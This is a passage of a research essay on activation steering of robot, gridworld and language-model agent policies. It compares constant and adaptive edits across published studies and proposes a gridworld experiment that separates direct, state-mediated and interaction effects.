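| **Constant, 5** | 70.8% | 71.6% |
| **Constant, 10** | 71.3% | 57.9% |
| **Constant, 20** | 27.4% | 1.9% |
| **PID controller** | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| **RL controller** | 73.9% | 76.1% |

Babu and colleagues say the failures happened because a constant edit can't adapt as the task unfolds. When the arm had to put a mug in a microwave, a constant edit lifted the mug so high that it hit the microwave's top, whereas the RL controller weakened the edit while the mug was going in. An interaction could arise this way, because the edit does most harm in a position it created. But free runs can't show how many failures began in such positions and how many came from worse choices in ordinary ones.

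The LIBERO results also support adaptive control less than they appear to. The PID controller preserved success but hardly steered the arm. The researchers' measure of height, which combines how far and how long the arm stays above a threshold, rose by only 1% to 2%. An edit that barely changes the arm's behaviour is unlikely to ruin the task. The RL controller may have succeeded partly because it was trained to complete the tasks.

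The results on a second set of tasks, from BridgeData V2, are more convincing. The constant edit and the RL controller each raised the height measure from about 39 to 48. Success fell from 40% to 12.5% with the constant edit but rose to 47.6% with the controller.

Constant edits can also help. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds fixed vectors to another robot model, π0.5, in the direction that reinforcement learning had shifted its activations. On one group of LIBERO tasks, success rose from 95.4% to 98.8% at the highest strength tested. On another, it rose from 82.8% to 88.2% at the lowest strength but fell to 73.2% at four times that strength. The harm therefore depends on the edit's direction and strength as well as on whether it adapts.

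*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the right steering direction generally depends on the robot's state, because the same change in action can have different physical effects in different states.

Das and colleagues tested adaptive edits on eight simulated quadrotors flying to their goals among obstacles. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses at each step how to scale and shift a few features of the frozen policy's activations. The three tasks were to make the quadrotors follow set velocities, fly in square formations, or avoid surveillance cameras. They tested every method in the same 1,000 room layouts for each task. In the table, the first number is the error or camera exposure (lower is better), and the percentage is the share of runs without a collision.

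| Method | Velocity | Formation | Cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No edit** | 0.322 (99.0%) | 0.280 (99.5%) | 3,597 (99.1%) |
| **Fixed shift along one feature** | 0.305 (99.0%) | 0.466 (22.3%) | not tested |
| **Adaptive, multiply only** | 0.318 (98.8%) | 0.276 (99.2%) | 3,453 (97.0%) |
| **Adaptive, shift only** | 0.129 (80.6%) | 0.096 (76.4%) | 1,261 (45.8%) |
| **Adaptive, multiply and shift** | 0.085 (98.7%) | 0.086 (98.5%) | 1,151 (96.5%) |

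The full edit barely changed the share of quadrotors that reached their goals safely. The share was 90% with the edit and 89% without it for velocity, 99% and nearly 100% for formation, and 91% and 92% for cameras. The shift-only edit also adapted at every step but caused many collisions, so adaptation alone does not keep an edit safe. For formation flying, retraining the policy's weights with the same amount of practice led to a larger error (0.199) and more collisions than the full edit.

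Das and colleagues conclude that small edits at each step compound into large changes over a run. This is plausible, but their free runs do not test it. The second network can multiply a feature by anything from 0.5 to 10, so some edits may change the next action a lot. Replaying the original recordings with the edit on would show how much the edit changes the next action.

These robot studies would first need different scores, because arm height, formation error and camera exposure depend only on the robots' states. One suitable score would be the upward speed that the policy commands.

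### Two routes to one goal

The agent in *Policy Gradient Steering* moves on a three-by-three grid. It starts at the left end of the middle row, and its goal is at the right end. The centre square is blocked, so the agent has to take the upper or lower route. The unedited agent takes the upper route in 43% of runs. The experiment tests whether each method can make the agent prefer either route.

Three of the methods learn from activations recorded on the two routes. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) subtracts the average activation on one route from the average on the other and uses the difference as the steering vector. K-Steer trains a classifier to tell the routes apart and pushes the activations towards the desired class. COAST builds a filter from the patterns typical of each route.

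| Method | Takes upper route when steered up | Takes lower route when steered down |
|---|---|---|
| **No edit** | 43% | 57% |
| **Random vector** | 45% | 57% |
| **CAA** | 41% | 52% |
| **K-Steer** | 45% | 56% |
| **COAST** | 49% | 51% |
| **Policy gradient steering** | 82% | 83% |
| **Fine-tuning the weights** | 86% | 92% |

The three contrastive methods did little better than a random vector because the activations they compare differ only after the agent has chosen a route. The network has no memory, and at the start square it receives the same observation whichever way the agent is about to turn. Its activations there are therefore identical for both routes, and subtracting them gives zero. A vector built from later squares reflects where the choice led and does not necessarily affect the choice itself.

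Policy gradient steering instead uses the agent's actions. For each action the agent took, it calculates which change in the activations would have made that action more likely, and weights that change by whether the run followed the desired route. Even at the same square, the change that makes going up more likely differs from the one for going down. Researchers average the weighted changes into a fixed vector that they can add or remove.

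Not every contrastive vector fails this way. The top-right vector for the maze came from two different images, so the activations already differed before the mouse moved.

The paper's chess experiment scores the next move in fixed puzzle positions, which measures only a direct effect. Its simulated football experiment counts passes over whole matches, which gives B00 and B11. The researchers set each football edit to change the action probabilities by a similar amount on average, but the team went from 13 attempted passes per match before any edit to 64 with policy gradient steering, 18 with a random vector and 10 with fine-tuning. The counts varied widely between matches, but they suggest that the size of a change in policy is a poor guide to its total effect.

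### Language-model agents and branching runs

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, added vectors to the activations of language models carrying out tasks such as online shopping and household chores in simulated environments. They built a vector for each new task from earlier runs of similar tasks, contrasting successful runs with failed ones, or useful steps with wasted ones. These vectors raised Qwen3-8B's average score on four benchmarks from 30.6 to 36.3, whereas a single contrastive activation addition (CAA) vector for all tasks lowered it to 22.8. The single vector raised success on household tasks from 40% to 47% but cut the shopping score from 46 to 21.

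The task-specific vector stays the same throughout a run, so an edit to a language-model agent can help without changing at every step. The scores also come from runs in which the agent acts freely.

Two papers from October 2026 use branching, which means starting new runs from the middle of old ones. Both steer agents without editing activations. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,864 runs of two language-model agents on three benchmarks. They returned to every step except the last in each run, inserted one of four kinds of message, and let the agent finish. The kinds of message included an instruction to reflect on its goal and a next action supplied by a stronger model.

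This produced about 82,000 continuations. In tasks that involve operating simulated apps, a message at a random step of a successful run lowered the score by up to 0.14 on average for one agent and 0.32 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best steps for steering also differed greatly between the four kinds of message, with correlations of only 0.02 to 0.19. The effect of steering therefore depended heavily on both the message and the state in which it arrived.

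In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) used branching to train a separate model that monitors an agent and intervenes when it drifts from its goal. They sampled states from earlier runs, tried several interventions in each, and compared the results with continuations without intervention. The model raised performance on seven question-answering benchmarks by 6.7 points after training, compared with 1.8 points before.

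The two papers use different baselines. Shen and colleagues averaged several unsteered continuations from the same state. Li and colleagues subtracted the score of the one recorded run. A successful run already has the highest score, so its continuation cannot score higher. If the agent chooses its actions partly at random, some successful runs would have failed on a second attempt even without a message, and Li and colleagues' method would count those failures as harm from steering.

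A branch measures the full effect of steering from that point on. Suppose that a researcher restores a recorded state s and finishes the run once with an edit on and once with it off. Let V_1(s) and V_0(s) be the expected total scores from s to the end of the run. Then

V_1(s) − V_0(s) = [g_1(s) − g_0(s)] + the expected difference in score over all later steps.

Only the term in brackets is the direct effect at s. The rest of the formula mixes direct, state-mediated and interaction effects, because the two agents may be in different states at later steps. Branching at the first step of a run measures the total effect on the whole run, while branching at the last step measures only a direct effect. In the door-and-coin example, branching from outside the door gives one coin with the edit and none without it, although the edit has no direct effect on coins there.

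How long the steering lasts also matters. When a stronger model supplies one action, the agent goes back to its usual policy afterward, so the intervention is much like an edit applied for a single step. The instruction to reflect applies before every later action, so it is more like an edit that stays on.

### Proposal: all four averages in the two-route gridworld

The two-route gridworld would be a good place to measure all four averages for the first time. An appendix to *Policy Gradient Steering* lists the action probabilities on every square with and without the vector that favours the upper route. These are enough to calculate what the experiment should find. The table does so for two scores: the share of steps on which the agent tries to move into a wall, and the share on which it moves towards the goal by the upper route. (The second score counts a return to the start from the lower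 route.)

| | Moves into a wall | Follows the upper route |
|---|---|---|
| **B00** | 6.9% | 41.0% |
| **B10** | 9.9% | 46.4% |
| **B01** | 7.0% | 66.8% |
| **B11** | 12.6% | 69.6% |
| **Direct effect** | +3.0 points | +5.4 points |
| **State-mediated effect** | +0.1 points | +25.8 points |
| **Interaction term** | +2.6 points | −2.6 points |
| **Total effect** | +5.7 points | +28.6 points |

For moves into a wall, the two separate effects add up to a rise of only 3.1 points, and the interaction is almost half of the total. Most of the interaction comes from the square in the top-right corner. The vector makes the agent more likely to go up, which leads to the upper route from the start square but into the outer wall from that corner. The chance of hitting a wall in the corner rises from 6% to 25%, and the share of steps spent there rises from 11% to 23%.

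Most of the vector's effect on following the upper route is state-mediated. The choice at the start square matters most, and once the agent has turned upwards, the original policy would follow the route as well as the steered one. The interaction is negative, mainly because the vector makes the agent worse at leaving the top-right corner.

The calculation assumes that an agent that moves into a wall stays where it is. It predicts average path lengths of 4.33 steps without the vector and 4.59 with it, close to the published 4.36 and 4.51. However, the published probabilities are averages over five separately fitted vectors, and an agent that follows average probabilities may not behave like the average of five agents.

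The proposed experiment would therefore treat each vector separately:

1. Run the original agent 1,000 times from the start square, and do the same for the edited agent. Save every observation.
2. Replay both sets of observations with the vector off and on, and read the action probabilities each time.
3. Calculate the four averages for both scores, and report the split in both orders.
4. Repeat the experiment at several vector strengths, because the interaction should shrink faster than the direct effect as the edit gets weaker.
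5. Repeat it with the CAA vector, to find out whether it has any direct effect at the start square.

Because the environment has only seven squares, the researcher can also calculate the exact answer for each vector. Any difference between this answer and the replay estimate beyond sampling error would point to a mistake in the replay code. Such a mistake would be much harder to spot with a robot or a language model.

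A branch from the start square would be a useful additional check. According to the published probabilities, the edited agent should make 0.28 more moves into a wall per run than the original agent. Only 0.04 of these should come from the first step.

### Practical traps

The interaction combines four averages, so its sampling error can be large even when each average looks precise. Much of this error cancels if the researcher first calculates g_1(s) − g_0(s) for every recorded state, then subtracts its average over the original recording from its average over the edited one. For moves into a wall in the gridworld, this method would give a standard error of roughly 0.4 points with 100 runs of each agent. If the researcher instead sampled one action per state and used a separate batch of 100 runs for each average, the standard error would be nearly 3 points, which is larger than the interaction.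 Steps within a run are not independent, so the researcher should calculate the standard error from the variation between whole runs.

Both gridworld agents visit all seven squares, but a steered robot may enter positions that the original policy would never reach, and policies can do badly in unfamiliar situations. Zlotnikov and colleagues abruptly turned their robots so that the person each robot was following left its camera's view. After the largest turns, the three policies lost 81%, 91% and 95% of their usual success, even though a scripted controller could often find the person again using the robots' ordinary movements.

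A low B01 may therefore reflect confusion in unfamiliar states more than what the edit was meant to change. Leaving these states out would be worse, because they may contain most of the interaction, as the room with the coin does. A better solution is to report their share of the recording and show their contribution to B01 separately.

If an edit makes a model more cautious, the original model may copy that cautious style when it reads the edited model's transcript. B01 then includes this imitation as a state-mediated effect, along with any real change in the environment. To estimate the imitation, the researcher can have the original model rewrite the edited model's private reasoning while leaving the commands and the environment's responses unchanged. If B01 changes much, the wording caused part of the effect.

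The direct effect also depends on what counts as a step. If each token is a step, the edited model has to continue sentences that the original model began, so it may have little chance to choose a different command. If each complete message is a step, the edited model can write a new command from the beginning, and the same change in behaviour becomes part of the direct effect. Researchers should state which definition they used, and two studies are comparable only if they used the same one.

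**Controllers that depend on earlier steps.** Unlike constant vectors, adaptive controllers can depend on what happened at earlier steps. The PID controller keeps a running total of past errors, and Das and colleagues' steering network takes its own previous edit as input. In a replay, the researcher must either restore these values from the edited agent's run or let the controller recalculate them from the recorded states. B10 requires recalculation because the original agent's recording contains no earlier edits to restore. The controller may then respond to an error it can never reduce, because its edits do not move the recorded robot. In that case, the PID controller's running total keeps growing, and B10 can show a much stronger edit than the controller would ever apply when running freely.
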